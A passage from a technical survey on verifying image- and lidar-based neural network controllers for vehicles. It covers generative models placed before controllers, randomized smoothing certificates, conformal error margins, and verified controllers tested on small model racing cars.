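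A simulator also makes the blend easy to improve. It could render each position a third time, at a density of 0.015, and the verifier could then blend only pictures with neighbouring densities. Halfway between the pictures at 0.015 and 0.03, the implied density is nearly uniform, at 0.022 at 10 m and 0.020 at 100 m. A small pixel ball around the blend could cover much of the remaining difference.

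The blend is harder to fix for low sun than for fog. As the sun sinks, shadow edges move across the road, but the blend darkens the whole road at once and leaves every shadow in place, so a strength of 0.60 does not correspond to any height of the sun. More renders would help here too, but sharp shadow edges require much finer steps between renders than fog does.

Even a perfect interpolation would describe only CARLA's weather. The steering network reacted very differently to CARLA's fog and the formula's fog, although the two looked similar. The difference between CARLA's fog and real fog could affect a network just as much, and it is harder to measure because nobody can photograph the same street from the same position at the same moment with and without fog.

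### An image generator in front of the controller

Blending requires rendered pictures of every position. A generator, a network that draws pictures, can instead fill in the positions between its training examples. Its inputs are the state of the vehicle, such as its position and heading, and usually a few random numbers, called latent variables, which account for everything else that differs between pictures. If G is the generator and C the controller, the combined network computes

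command = C(G(state, z))

The image is now an intermediate result inside one larger network, whose inputs are the state and the latent variables z. A verifier can bound the command over a range of states without a pixel-level description of the images.

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) uses this idea to verify a controller for a small aircraft taxiing along a runway at 5 m/s. The controller uses pictures from a camera on the wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle between its heading and that line. A fixed rule then computes the steering angle. The generator was trained on 10,000 pictures of a 200 m stretch of runway in the flight simulator X-Plane. It is part of a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a second network is trained to distinguish the generator's pictures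 from the simulator's and the generator is trained to make that harder.

The combined network has four inputs: position, heading and two latent variables. Katz and colleagues divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells, each covering 17 cm of position and about half a degree of heading. For every cell, the verifier computed the smallest and largest steering angle over all states in the cell and all allowed latent values. The equations of motion then gave the cells that the aircraft could reach next. The program worked backwards from the cells off the runway and marked every cell from which the aircraft might leave the runway; all the other cells are safe.

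The proof covers any starting point on the runway with a reasonably small heading error. If the aircraft starts within 10 degrees of straight ahead, the controller also brings it close to the centre line within 16 seconds and keeps it there. This is much more useful than a proof about one picture, because it covers a whole closed-loop run and its property P is about the aircraft's position.

The proof also relies on heavy simplification. The controller uses grey pictures of 8 by 16 pixels, reduced from colour pictures of 200 by 360, which cuts the input from 216,000 numbers to 128. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) lists this reduction among the steps that made the proof feasible, along with replacing the original generator with a smaller network that imitates it. Pictures this small may be enough to show a white line on a dark runway,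 but they would not show a pedestrian 50 m ahead.

The proof covers only images that the generator G can produce. The verifier passes ranges of states and latent values through G, and only the resulting images reach the controller C. If no combination of inputs makes G produce an image with a puddle, the proof holds even if a puddle would cause C to steer the aircraft off the runway. Katz and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave other weather and times of day to future work.

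A generator can also produce images that no camera would record. Their generator often produced flawed images near the edges of the latent range, so they restricted both latent variables from ±1 to ±0.8. The proof therefore covers 64% of the latent area used in training. The restriction is legitimate if the discarded images are unrealistic, and it hardly changed their coverage measure. But they chose it after seeing their first verification results, and a reviewer of a safety argument would want that choice fixed beforehand.

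### Generators for vehicles and for learned disturbances

Verifiers now handle the taxiing network easily. Ladner and colleagues report that in the 2026 VNN-COMP contest, nine tools solved all 60 instances of a benchmark based on it. However, the benchmark's properties concern how closely simple linear models approximate the combined network, not whether the aircraft stays on the runway.

Another benchmark in the contest is closer to driving. A generator network takes a distance and four latent variables for the surroundings, and produces an image of 32 by 32 or 64 by 64 pixels showing a vehicle at that distance ahead. A second network estimates the distance from the image. The tools must prove or refute that the estimate stays close to the distance given to the generator. The best tools solved 20 of the 21 instances, with 8 proofs and 12 counterexamples. Some of the networks have tens of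 millions of weights, but verification is again manageable because there are only a few input numbers.

The 12 counterexamples are hard to interpret. If the generator receives 20 m and the second network estimates 25 m, the second network may have misjudged the picture, or the generator may have drawn the vehicle too small. The second network is also the generator's training opponent, not a perception network from a car. The benchmark is a good test of verifiers but provides little evidence about distance estimation on the road.

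Generators can also learn a disturbance instead of a scene. One such network takes a clean image and latent values describing a change, and produces the changed image for a classifier. In the contest's version, the change is a shear of handwritten digits. Six tools solved all 72 instances, 64 of them with proofs. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* devotes a chapter to such learned shifts. Much of the chapter deals with S-shaped functions, which a straight line fits badly over a wide range. Its verifier starts with rough bounds and tightens them only where they are loose enough to produce a false counterexample.

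Shear is a convenient test because its exact formula could be used to find the generator's errors. The approach would be most valuable for changes that have no formula, such as snow on a windscreen, but in those cases there is no exact answer to check the generator against.

### Removing the random inputs

Latent variables have no physical meaning, which makes proofs looser. An engineer can say that a car is between 6 and 8 m away, but not which values of a latent variable correspond to ordinary daylight. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore removes them, using a generator that produces exactly one image for each state.

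They tested it on a braking controller in CARLA. A car at about 6 m/s approaches a stopped vehicle 6 to 8 m ahead, and a small network turns each 96×96-pixel greyscale image into a brake command between 0 and 1. The car must not collide, and after 2 seconds it must be within 3.5 m of the vehicle. The second condition rules out stopping far too early.

The training gives more weight to errors in the parts of the picture that most affect the controller's brake command. To find these parts, a program covers one patch at a time and records how much the command changes. A second loss term penalizes any difference between the brake commands for the generated picture and the simulator's picture. The table compares the result with a GAN that has two latent variables. The table's pixel errors are converted from the published squared errors.

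| Measure, braking system | GAN with latent variables | Generator without them |
|---|---|---|
| Typical pixel error, grey levels | 41 | 23 |
| Average error in brake command | 0.12 | 0.025 |
| Average deviation from the simulated drive, share of the state range | 5.3% | 4.5% |
| Average width of the bounds on the safety margin | 1.83 m | 0.48 m |

The bounds on the safety margin narrowed by a factor of almost four, which can decide whether a proof succeeds when the car starts only 6 m away. The drives improved much less, from 5.3% to 4.5%. The new generator's images are also still inaccurate, with a typical error of 23 grey levels, which is larger than the radius of any pixel ball in the traffic sign benchmark.

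Geng, Li and colleagues accept such errors because the controller ignores most of the background, but the generator then suits only this controller. When they gave the second term far more weight, the pictures became much worse while the brake commands stayed accurate, and they note that the generator was then fitting the controller instead of the camera. After any change to the controller, engineers would have to check the generator again and perhaps retrain it.

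The proofs hold for the loop that contains the generator. Extending a proof to the simulator's camera would require finding the largest possible difference, over all states, between the brake commands computed from generated and simulated images, and adding it to the verifier's range at each step. The published figure of 0.025 is an average over test pictures, so a rare large error could still invalidate the conclusion.

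Removing the latent variables also removes real variation. Geng, Li and colleagues regard the variation these variables produce as spurious, which is reasonable in a simulation where the same state always gives nearly the same picture. On a road, a stopped vehicle 7 m ahead may be white or black, sunlit or in shadow, clean or covered in snow. A generator that produces one picture per distance covers only one of these cases. A driving proof needs latent variables with a meaning, such as the height of the sun or the colour of the vehicle, whose ranges an engineer can take from the design domain.

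### Reconstructed streets and diffusion models

Designers build a simulator's streets, but software can also reconstruct a scene from photographs. Gaussian splatting, a popular method, represents the scene as many fuzzy blobs in space, each with a position, shape, colour and opacity. To draw a picture, a program projects the blobs onto the image and blends them from front to back.

*Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) computes bounds on every picture that such a scene can produce as the camera moves through a range of positions and angles. Most drawing steps are smooth enough for the linear bounds that verifiers already use, but sorting the blobs by distance is not. If the camera's position is uncertain, any of several blobs might be in front, and a careless bound would count each of them fully, so a pixel could appear white although no blob is white. The method therefore replaces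 the sorting with a comparison of each pair of blobs, which gives the same picture and allows tighter bounds.

Their program handled scenes with more than 750,000 blobs. It computes the darkest and brightest possible values for each pixel, which a verifier can use as its starting point. Unlike the flat-scene formula, it handles parallax and hidden objects correctly, as far as the reconstruction is correct. The object-by-object method of Estornell and colleagues needs separate data on what lies behind each object, whereas photographs from several viewpoints supply much of this. Because each pixel has its own range, the bounds also allow combinations of pixel values that no camera position would produce.

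This seems the most promising route to proofs about real streets, because the scene comes from real photographs and the camera's movement is measured in physical units. But the reconstruction has its own errors, especially from viewpoints far from any photograph. *QuantileGS* (2026) gives conformal bounds on the error in each rendered colour, which hold with a chosen probability. A proof that used these bounds would also hold only with some probability. A scene photographed in dry weather also contains no rain, so weather would still have to come from a formula or another generator.

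Diffusion models generate some of the most realistic images today, but they are hard to verify because they start from random noise and apply a large network many times, removing a little noise at each step. A verifier has to propagate its bounds through every step, and the bounds loosen each time. *Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models* (2025) describes proofs about small diffusion models that generate paths for a vehicle or robot rather than images. The experiments needed short paths, few diffusion steps and a version that uses randomness only at the start, and they still took considerably longer than those with GANs. A street image has thousands of times as many values as a short path, so verifying a diffusion model that generates one would be much harder.

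### Measuring how many real pictures a generator covers

Katz and colleagues proposed measuring coverage directly, as the share of training pictures that lie within a set distance of the generator's closest output. An optimization program searches for that output for each picture. With this measure, they identified a poor generator that never drew certain dashes of the centre line. Their better generator had its largest error near the edge of the range of states, where it drew the edge line at a slightly wrong angle.

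A distance of 1 in their measure could mean that one pixel changes from white to black or that all 128 pixels change by about 23 grey levels. In either case, the real picture lies outside the verified set, because the proof covers only generated pictures. If the verifier also allowed a small ball of noise around every generated picture, the proof would cover any real picture within that radius of a generated one. Katz and colleagues mention adding such noise as future work. This would combine the two kinds of set, with the generator accounting for large changes and the ball for small ones.

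Most researchers who build generators use a method that takes less computation, in which they compare a sample of generated pictures with a sample of real ones. The standard score, called recall, can be badly misleading. For example, ten real pictures might show a street in evenly spaced fog densities, numbered 0 to 9, while a generator produces only 0, 1, 8 and 9. Each generated picture gets a circle that reaches its nearest generated neighbour, here at a distance of 1, and recall is the share of real pictures that fall inside at least one circle. These are 0, 1, 2, 7, 8 and 9, so recall is 60%. If the generator gets worse and produces only 0 and 9, each circle reaches the other generated picture and covers all ten real ones, so recall rises to 100%.

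*M3-Score* (2026), a paper on medical images, explains this flaw and uses a measure with circles around the real pictures instead. A real picture counts as covered if a generated one lies closer to it than its real neighbours do. In the example, this score correctly falls from 60% to 40% when the generator gets worse. *CADMA* (2026) also warns that recall can be high for generators that cover the real data poorly. It matches generated pictures to real ones within each neighbourhood to show where there are too few or too many generated pictures. Having too many is harmless for a proof, because a verifier gives rare and common outputs of the generator equal weight.

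A list of the real scenes a generator fails to produce is more useful to a safety engineer than a single score. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (2026) reports the distance from each real picture to its nearest generated one and shows the worst cases side by side. Comparing four generators this way also reveals pictures that all of them miss. For a driving system, the list might include wet cobbles or a low sun behind a bridge. Engineers could then collect more data for these scenes or exclude them from the proof's stated scope.

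Pixel distance is a doubtful measure because similar images can still lead to different commands. Geng, Li and colleagues measured the error in the command, which is closer to what matters for safety. Using both measures would be more informative than using either alone, since a network can give the same command for two very different images by accident.

All these measures depend on which real pictures have been collected. Katz and colleagues measured coverage on the generator's own training pictures, which all came from a simulator, and a generator tends to do better on pictures it has learned from. A fair test needs new recordings from the road. If 300 independent new pictures were all covered, one could be 95% confident that the generator misses no more than about 1% of pictures from the same source. At 30 frames per second, 1% is still 1,080 frames per hour of driving, and these would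 probably come in clusters, such as when the car drives through a bank of fog.

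## Certificates based on random sampling for cameras and lidar

A verifier has to bound the values in every layer of a network, which becomes impractical for a full-size detector. According to *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline* (Liu, Chi and colleagues, 2026), even a basic method may need more than 5,000 GB of memory for a YOLO network with 640 by 640 pixel input images. Sampling methods only run the network many times and count its outputs, so they work for networks of any design. Their guarantees hold with a stated probability, whose meaning depends on where the random samples come from.

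### Voting on noisy copies

Randomised smoothing turns an existing classifier into a new one. A program makes many copies of a picture, adds independent random noise to every pixel value in each copy, runs the network on all of them and returns the most frequent answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Suppose that, over all possible noisy copies, the network gives the leading answer with probability pA and the runner-up with probability pB. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the majority cannot change if the picture changes by a straight-line distance of less than

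R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33.

The proof compares two clouds of noisy copies, one around the original picture and one around the changed picture. If the change is small, the clouds overlap heavily, and the network classifies any copy in the overlap the same way. In the worst case, all the misclassified copies lie on the side the cloud moves towards. A change of size r then lowers the share of correctly classified copies from pA to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ). With σ = 0.25 and pA = 0.99, this share is 88% at r = 0.29 and falls to 50% at r = 0.58, the certified radius. Without further knowledge of the network, no larger radius can be certified.

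A radius of 0.58 is very small for an image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and changing all of them by d gives a change with a straight-line size of 388d, so the certificate covers a uniform change of only about 0.4 grey levels. In the earlier fog example, the dark car changed by 119 grey levels, and the certificate covers a change of that size in at most one pixel value.

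Taking more samples hardly increases the radius. Even if all of 100,000 noisy copies give the same answer, the radius is only 0.95, or about 0.6 grey levels, at 99.9% confidence. More noise increases the radius but also makes the objects harder to recognise. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, a smoothed network with σ = 0.25 classified 67% of the pictures correctly, and 49% with a certified radius of at least 0.5. With σ = 1, the best setting for a radius of 3, a smoothed network classified 44% correctly, and 12% with a certified radius of at least 3.

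Each of these certificates took 110 seconds to compute. A vote with only 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, but it gives an answer without a radius, and the program abstained on 12% of the pictures. Current processors are faster, but a vote still needs 100 runs while the original network needs one. The guarantee applies only to the vote, so a car would have to use the smoothed network while driving.

### Random camera angles and random fog

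The same formula gives much larger sets if the randomness acts on a physical quantity instead of on each pixel. Suppose the program turns the camera's view left or right by random angles with a standard deviation of 1 degree. One turn followed by another equals a single turn by the sum of their angles, so the proof still holds with σ and R measured in degrees. With pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the majority cannot change for any turn of less than 2.3 degrees. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a turn at this limit moves the centre of the picture by about 41 pixels. The limit does not depend on how many pixels change.

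In *Certifiably Trustworthy Deep Learning Systems at Scale*, Li (2023) reports certificates of this kind for 70.0% of ImageNet pictures, guaranteeing correct classification under any brightness change of up to 40%. If the 40% is a share of the full scale, it equals 102 grey levels, more than 250 times the uniform change covered in the previous example.

Camera-motion smoothing applies the idea to the camera's position. If random sideways shifts had a standard deviation of 5 cm, the same probabilities would certify shifts of up to 12 cm. Because of parallax, making the shifted copies requires a 3D model of the scene. A car would also need this model while driving, since the vote uses the copies. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* extends this line of work from labels to a robot's actions. Durand and colleagues give deterministic guarantees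 for camera movement, but these require flat scenes and networks small enough for a verifier to handle.

Two Gaussian blurs in a row make one wider Gaussian blur, but many effects do not combine this way. Two equal motion blurs, for example, do not make a longer one of the same shape. *GSmooth* (2022) extends smoothing to such effects, though its certified accuracy is lower for pixelation and non-Gaussian blurs than for rotation. Another solution is to take closely spaced values across the parameter's range and apply ordinary noise smoothing at each. If the certified radius around each value reaches far enough towards the next, the certificates cover the whole range.

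The fog formula does add up. Adding fog of density β₁ and then fog of density β₂ gives the same picture as adding β₁ + β₂ at once, provided the fog light stays the same. Since a density cannot be negative, the random densities have to come from a one-sided distribution. With an exponential distribution of mean m, the overlap argument gives

R = m · ln[1 / (2(1 − pA))]

If m is 0.01 per metre (a visibility of 300 m) and pA is 0.99, then R is 0.039 per metre. The majority would stay the same in any fog with visibility above about 77 m, even though the dark car at 50 m would change by up to 131 grey levels.

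Reaching 99% would be hard because about 2% of the random copies have fog denser than the certified limit, and the network would have to be right on at least half of those. The program would also need the distance to every pixel, and voting would add more fog to already foggy pictures.

### Lidar points that move, appear or vanish

Chu, Li and Li (2022), in *TPC*, applied smoothing to networks that classify point clouds. They used ModelNet40, which contains isolated objects from 40 categories, and represented most objects by 64 points. At 99.9% confidence, they certified 81.3% of the objects for rotation by any angle about one fixed axis. For rotation about any axis, they certified 69.2% for angles up to 10 degrees and 55.5% for angles up to 15 degrees.

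Sampling also certifies more objects than deterministic bounds do when scans are detailed. For rotations of up to 3 degrees about a fixed axis with 1,024 points per object, Chu and colleagues certified 90.5% of the objects, compared with 32.3% for DeepG3D, a deterministic verifier. DeepG3D's bounds loosen as the number of points grows, while the smoothed network benefits from the extra detail.

Rotation is relevant to driving because other cars turn and a lidar can be mounted at a slight angle. These certificates do not cover fog, because they assume that the number of points stays the same. Chu and colleagues also certified objects against small movements of individual points, up to a total Euclidean distance of 0.1 on a scale where the object fits in a sphere of radius 1. For a car 4.6 m long, that is about 3 cm if all 64 points move the same distance, or 24 cm if only one moves, whereas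 points in the fog chamber moved by metres.

The analysis leaves out shifts because the usual preparation centres each object and scales it to the same size. This works for a clean, isolated object, but a single false return from fog 10 m in front of a car would make the program shrink the car to about a quarter of its normal size.

*PointGuard* (2021) addresses added and missing points. It draws many random subsets of the points, classifies each subset and takes a majority vote. Suppose each subset contains 16 of 1,024 points, and 90% of the subsets vote "car". If 30 points change, about 38% of the subsets contain at least one of them. Even if all of those subsets switched to the same wrong answer, "car" would keep 52% of the votes. In this example, the guarantee covers arbitrary changes to about 3% of the points. *PointCert* (2023) gives deterministic rather than probabilistic guarantees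 against the same kinds of change.

Fog can remove far more than 3% of the points, and it removes those on dark surfaces first. If it removed half the points at random instead, the vote would hardly change, because a random subset of the remaining points is also a random subset of the original ones. The certificate allows for any choice of missing points, but only for small numbers of them. A more useful set for fog would let many points vanish in an order determined by distance and reflectivity.

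### A camera and a lidar together

Fog and movement affect both sensors at once, so a certificate for a system that combines them should cover simultaneous changes to both inputs. Huang, Chu and colleagues (2025) present a method for this in *COMMIT*. In the CARLA simulator, they placed a car ahead of the test vehicle and either turned it by up to 30 degrees each way or varied its distance between 10 and 15 m. Each movement changes the camera image and the lidar scan consistently.

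A detector outputs numbers instead of a single label, so the method uses the median over the noisy copies instead of a majority vote. It divides the angles into 600 steps of 0.1 degrees and runs the detector on 1,000 noisy copies at each. Let M be the largest change between neighbouring steps, and σ the noise level, with subscripts x for the image and p for the points. The median confidence at any angle between the steps is at least as high as the lowest value, over all steps, of the quantile

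q = Φ( −√(Mₓ²/σₓ² + Mₚ²/σₚ²) )

If the square root equals 1, q is 16%, so the detector must be confident enough in 84% of the noisy copies at every step, not just half.

The table gives certified results at 95% confidence from the preprint by Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), which used 62 scenes for each movement. "Found" means that the detector's confidence stays at 0.8 or higher. "Box correct" means that the volume shared by the predicted and true boxes is at least half the total volume they cover together. All four detectors met both criteria in every scene before the car moved.

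| Detector | Sensors | Turned: found | Turned: box correct | 10–15 m: found | 10–15 m: box correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | Camera | 76% | 0% | 27% | 0% |
| SECOND | Lidar | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CLOCs | Both | 50% | 53% | 61% | 48% |
| FocalsConv | Both | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that detectors using both cameras and lidar are more robust. This holds for CLOCs when measured by box position, but the camera-only detector had more certified detections than CLOCs when the car turned. When the distance varied, FocalsConv had no certified detections, while the camera-only detector had 27%. The method of combining sensors appears to matter at least as much as the number of sensors.

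Some of the zeros come from loose bounds. When Huang and colleagues searched many positions directly, SECOND's box stayed correct in 55% of the scenes with a turned car and in 81% of those with a varying distance. Its zeros for finding the car may be due more to the threshold of 0.8 than to poor detection, since its box was certifiably correct in every scene for turns of up to 20 degrees. FocalsConv's zero for box position when the car turns is a real failure, because in all 62 scenes the search found an angle at which the box was wrong.

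The certificates also rest on the unproved assumption that, within each tiny step, the two most different inputs are those at its ends. Huang and colleagues checked this on random pairs of images, and it looks plausible for images. They describe no such check for lidar, where the assumption is more doubtful because a laser beam that slips off the edge of the turning car hits something metres behind it.

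The set is small, with one car, clear simulated weather and images of 64 by 87 pixels. Its entire distance range, 10 to 15 m, is within the 25.55 m stopping distance that the NIST study used for 30 mph. Certifying one scene for rotation takes 600,000 runs of the detector, or more than eight hours at 20 runs per second. Certification happens before deployment, so this is practical for a few scenes but not for every situation in a design domain.

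### Objects that disappear from YOLO

Liu and colleagues leave the detector unchanged and ask how often random noise makes it miss an object. Their property holds if at least one box of the right class overlaps the true box by half or more after non-maximum suppression, which discards a box if it overlaps a higher-scoring one of the same class. This property covers more of a working system than the YOLO benchmark in the VNN-COMP contest.

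The method uses 35,000 noisy copies to estimate a range for every output number. An optimization program then checks whether a correct box would remain for all outputs within these ranges. If it finds a problematic output, another 2,000 copies help determine whether the network is likely to produce it. The resulting guarantee is that, with 98% confidence, at least 98% of the random changes leave the object detected.

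The tests covered eight YOLO networks and 100 everyday photographs with 527 labelled objects. Each pixel value was changed by a random amount of at most 1 or 2 grey levels. Average times on a server with eight graphics processors ranged from 43 to 147 seconds, depending on the network. For YOLO11x, the published rates imply that about 71% of the objects received a certificate at 1 grey level and 62% at 2.

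Most of the remaining objects were probably missed even without noise. In a separate test with a million noisy copies per object, YOLO11x reliably detected 390 objects at 1 grey level and 379 at 2, so doubling the noise made little difference. Both noise levels are weaker than the 4.6 grey levels in the earlier example of a camera at night. Liu and colleagues also tested 40 images from their own automated vehicles, but with an epsilon of a third or two-thirds of a grey level, which is too small a change for a camera that stores 256 levels to record.

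A much simpler test supports the same guarantee. If an object had a 2% chance of disappearing in each noisy copy, the chance of detecting it in 194 copies in a row would be below 2%. So if the complete detector finds the object in all of 194 random copies, an engineer can make the same statement at 98% confidence, with about one two-hundredth of the samples. The longer method also provides ranges for all the outputs, which can be used to check for false boxes. But it takes more work mainly because it analyses the output in detail, which this guarantee does not require.

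### Randomness that comes from the road

In all these methods, a program draws the random samples. Engineers know the distribution because they chose it, and they can take as many independent samples as computing time allows. A 98% guarantee of this kind applies to artificial noise added to one picture, so it does not mean that the detector works in 98% of road scenes.

To learn about road scenes, engineers have to sample from the road. If a detector misses a proportion p of frames, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent frames is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives an upper bound at 95% confidence:

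p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a detector has no misses in 3,000 independent frames, its miss rate is at most about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. A single miss would raise the bound to 4.7/n, where n is the number of frames, or about 0.16%. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter use the same kind of bound for their noisy copies of an input.

Independence is hard to achieve in driving recordings. At 30 frames per second, 3,000 consecutive frames last 100 seconds and may show one street, one vehicle ahead and one kind of weather. If the scene changes substantially only every ten seconds, the recording contains about ten independent scenes, and the bound is 26% instead of 0.1%. Collecting 3,000 such scenes would take a little over eight hours, but a single day's drive would sample only that day's weather. A bound for fog would need thousands of scenes from many separate occurrences of fog.

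The test frames must also come from the same distribution as frames on the road. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If this distance between the road and test data is 5%, the bound on the miss rate rises from 0.1% to 5.1%. The actual miss rate can nearly reach this bound. Suppose the test data contain no fog, 5% of the frames on the road are foggy, and the detector misses everything in fog. Its miss rate on the road could then be almost 5.1%, and testing it on a million more clear frames would not reveal the failures in fog.

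Engineers cannot measure this distance directly from camera pictures, because no two recordings share a picture, so any two finite collections look completely different. They have to argue for a value, for instance from weather records, which give the frequency of fog but not of scenes that nobody thought to list.

### Error margins from past scenes

Conformal prediction uses past errors to put a margin around a numerical estimate, such as the distance to an object. Suppose engineers measure a network's distance error in 99 independent scenes and sort the errors from smallest to largest. If the 90th is 1.8 m, the system reports an estimate of 40 m as a range from 38.2 to 41.8 m. When a new scene comes from the same distribution, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100 errors, so it has at least a 90% chance of falling within the margin, regardless of the network's accuracy.

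The 90% guarantee is an average over all scenes. If fog makes up a tenth of them, the range could contain the true distance in 95% of clear scenes and only 45% of foggy ones. Engineers can compute a separate margin for each condition, but then they need enough scenes for each, and the vehicle has to recognise which condition it is in. For a guarantee of 99.9%, they need at least 999 scenes per condition, and with exactly that number the margin is the largest error in those scenes.

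Treating whole drives as the samples avoids the problem of dependent frames. Engineers record the largest error in each of 99 drives and take the 90th smallest of these values as the margin. With 90% probability, the error then stays within the margin throughout a new drive, even if its frames are very similar. This margin is usually wider than one based on single frames, and 99 independent drives take much longer to collect than 99 frames.

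Conformal margins can also supply the limit on perception error that a proof about the vehicle's motion needs at each step. The 2025 work on state-dependent conformal prediction mentioned at the beginning makes this limit depend on the vehicle's state. A network may estimate its position well on a straight road and badly in a bend, so a single margin for both would be needlessly wide on the straight. The resulting proof holds with the same probability as the margin and under the same assumption about the distribution.

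Several adjustments account for changes in the distribution of scenes. If the distribution on the road may differ from the recorded one by up to 5% in total variation, engineers can use the 95th smallest error instead of the 90th and keep a 90% guarantee. They cannot reach 99% this way, however many scenes they record, because errors could be unlimited in the entire 5%.

If engineers know how conditions in the recordings differ from those in actual driving, they can weight the recorded scenes to match. If fog makes up 2% of the recordings but 10% of the driving, each foggy scene counts five times. But with 1,000 scenes, the fog part of the margin depends on only 20 of them. Weighting also can't correct for a condition that was never recorded.

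A system can also adjust its margin while driving, widening it whenever an error exceeds it and slowly narrowing it otherwise. This requires measuring the true distance soon after each estimate, perhaps with a lidar that still works in the fog. Such methods control how often errors exceed the margin over a long drive. When the car enters a fog bank, the margin is still based on clear conditions, and it widens only after the first large errors.

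## Verified systems on real vehicles and the monitoring of their inputs

Most of the guarantees described so far concern recorded or simulated data. In a few studies, researchers have put a verified network, or one designed for verification, on a physical vehicle. The vehicles were small, but their real sensors exposed errors that the proofs did not cover.

### A racing car with an ideal lidar

Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, verified neural networks that steered an F1/10 car, a model racing car a tenth the size of a real one. The car drove at up to about 2.4 m/s along a hallway with a right-angled turn. Ten times a second, each network converted lidar readings directly into a steering angle of up to 15 degrees left or right.

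The proof needed a formula for what the lidar records at every position. In an empty hallway with flat walls, this is simple geometry. If d is the shortest distance to a wall and φ is the angle between a ray and that shortest line, the ray's reading is

y = d / cos φ

When the car turns slightly, the distance measured by a ray that grazes a wall changes a lot. If the wall is 0.75 m away, a turn of 2 degrees changes the reading of a ray pointing straight at it by less than a millimetre, but the reading of a ray 75 degrees from that direction rises from 2.90 m to 3.33 m. Near the corner, a ray may also hit any of several walls, and the verifier has to follow each possibility separately.

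The car's lidar has 1,081 rays, far too many for the verifier, so most of the networks used only 21. Ivanov and colleagues trained twelve controllers in simulation with two reinforcement learning methods, DDPG and its later variant TD3. In both, the network tries steering commands and learns from a score, which here rewarded every step without a crash and penalised sharp steering. Each controller had two hidden layers of 64 or 128 neurons.

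The goal was to prove that the car stays at least 0.3 m from the walls for 7 seconds, long enough to take the corner, from any starting point in a 20 cm range across the middle of the hallway. The verifier, Verisig, split this range into pieces 2 or 5 mm wide and calculated every position the car could reach from each. It proved the property for seven of the twelve controllers, typically taking one to two and a half hours per piece. About a tenth of that time was spent on the network and the rest on the models of the car and the lidar. With 41 lidar rays, Verisig finished 98 of 100 pieces for the smaller network, but with 61 it proved nothing.

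### What the real car did

Ivanov and colleagues then ran each controller in a real hallway of the same dimensions, ten times with most reflective surfaces covered and ten times with them uncovered. They counted a run as safe if the car did not hit a wall, which is a weaker requirement than staying 0.3 m away. The table groups their results by training method and by whether Verisig had completed a proof.

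| Controllers | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG, two with a proof | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| DDPG, four without | 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| TD3, five with a proof | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| TD3, one without | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

They conclude that verification correlates strongly with safe driving when the hallway resembles the model. The counts support the narrower claim that the lidar formula is fairly accurate once most reflections are gone. With the reflective surfaces covered, controllers with a proof drove safely in 91% of runs and those without one in 90%. With the surfaces uncovered, the two DDPG controllers with a proof crashed in 18 of 20 runs, a higher crash rate than the four without one had.

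The difficulty of a proof may be a better guide than whether it succeeded. Verisig completed all five TD3 proofs with 5 mm pieces but needed 2 mm pieces for DDPG, which suggests that the DDPG networks react more strongly to small changes in their inputs. The TD3 controllers also performed much better with the uncovered surfaces. But the easier proofs all belong to one training method, so twelve controllers are not enough to tell whether the better performance comes from lower sensitivity to input changes or from something else about the training method.

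The model did not account for reflected rays. When a shiny surface returned no echo, the sensor reported its maximum range of 5 m, so a wall 1 m away appeared as an opening. Ivanov and colleagues simulated this fault by deleting five random rays near the turn. Two DDPG controllers then completed 24% and 51% of runs safely, and two TD3 controllers completed 75% and 83%, which roughly matched the pattern seen in the hallway. Even knowing about the fault, they could not train a controller that tolerated it.

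### A noise model fitted to real scans

Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, tried to include the missing error in the proof. They trained a second network on 115 of the recorded runs to predict, from the car's position and heading, which rays the surfaces would deflect. The model sets those rays to the maximum range and leaves the others at their ideal values. A network that generated the readings directly would have reproduced them poorly, because its output changes smoothly with position, whereas the reading from a deflected ray jumps by metres.

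The version used in the proof predicted all 21 rays correctly in 87% of the scans. Waite and colleagues had too few runs to set any aside for testing, so this figure comes from the training data. The resulting steering error was small on average but reached the full range of 30 degrees in some scans.

They also compared crash rates in real and simulated runs. Three controllers drove safely in 80% to 90% of the real runs and in 88% to 98% of the simulated runs with the noise model. A fourth crashed in all ten real runs but drove safely in 29% of the simulated ones. If its true rate of safe runs were 29%, the probability of ten crashes in a row would be about 3%, so the noise model was probably too mild for this controller.

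For the proof, Waite and colleagues placed another small network in front of one of the better controllers to restore the missing rays. They then used Verisig to prove that the car takes the corner safely under the modelled noise. The proof had 8,236 pieces that took about three hours each, or 2.8 years of computing if run one after another.

The proof clearly improves on one that assumes an ideal lidar, but it covers only the deflected rays that the noise model predicts at each position. A glossy poster or a newly polished door would change which rays are deflected. Waite and colleagues left testing the verified system on the real car to future work.

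Newer proofs for this type of car are limited to simulation. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025), for example, uses 21 simulated rays and a track divided into a grid. *NeoRacer* (2026) describes a standardised one-twelfth-scale car that researchers could use to check whether the conditions assumed in a certificate hold during real drives. Using this car would make trials like the one in the hallway easier to repeat.

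### Perception contracts

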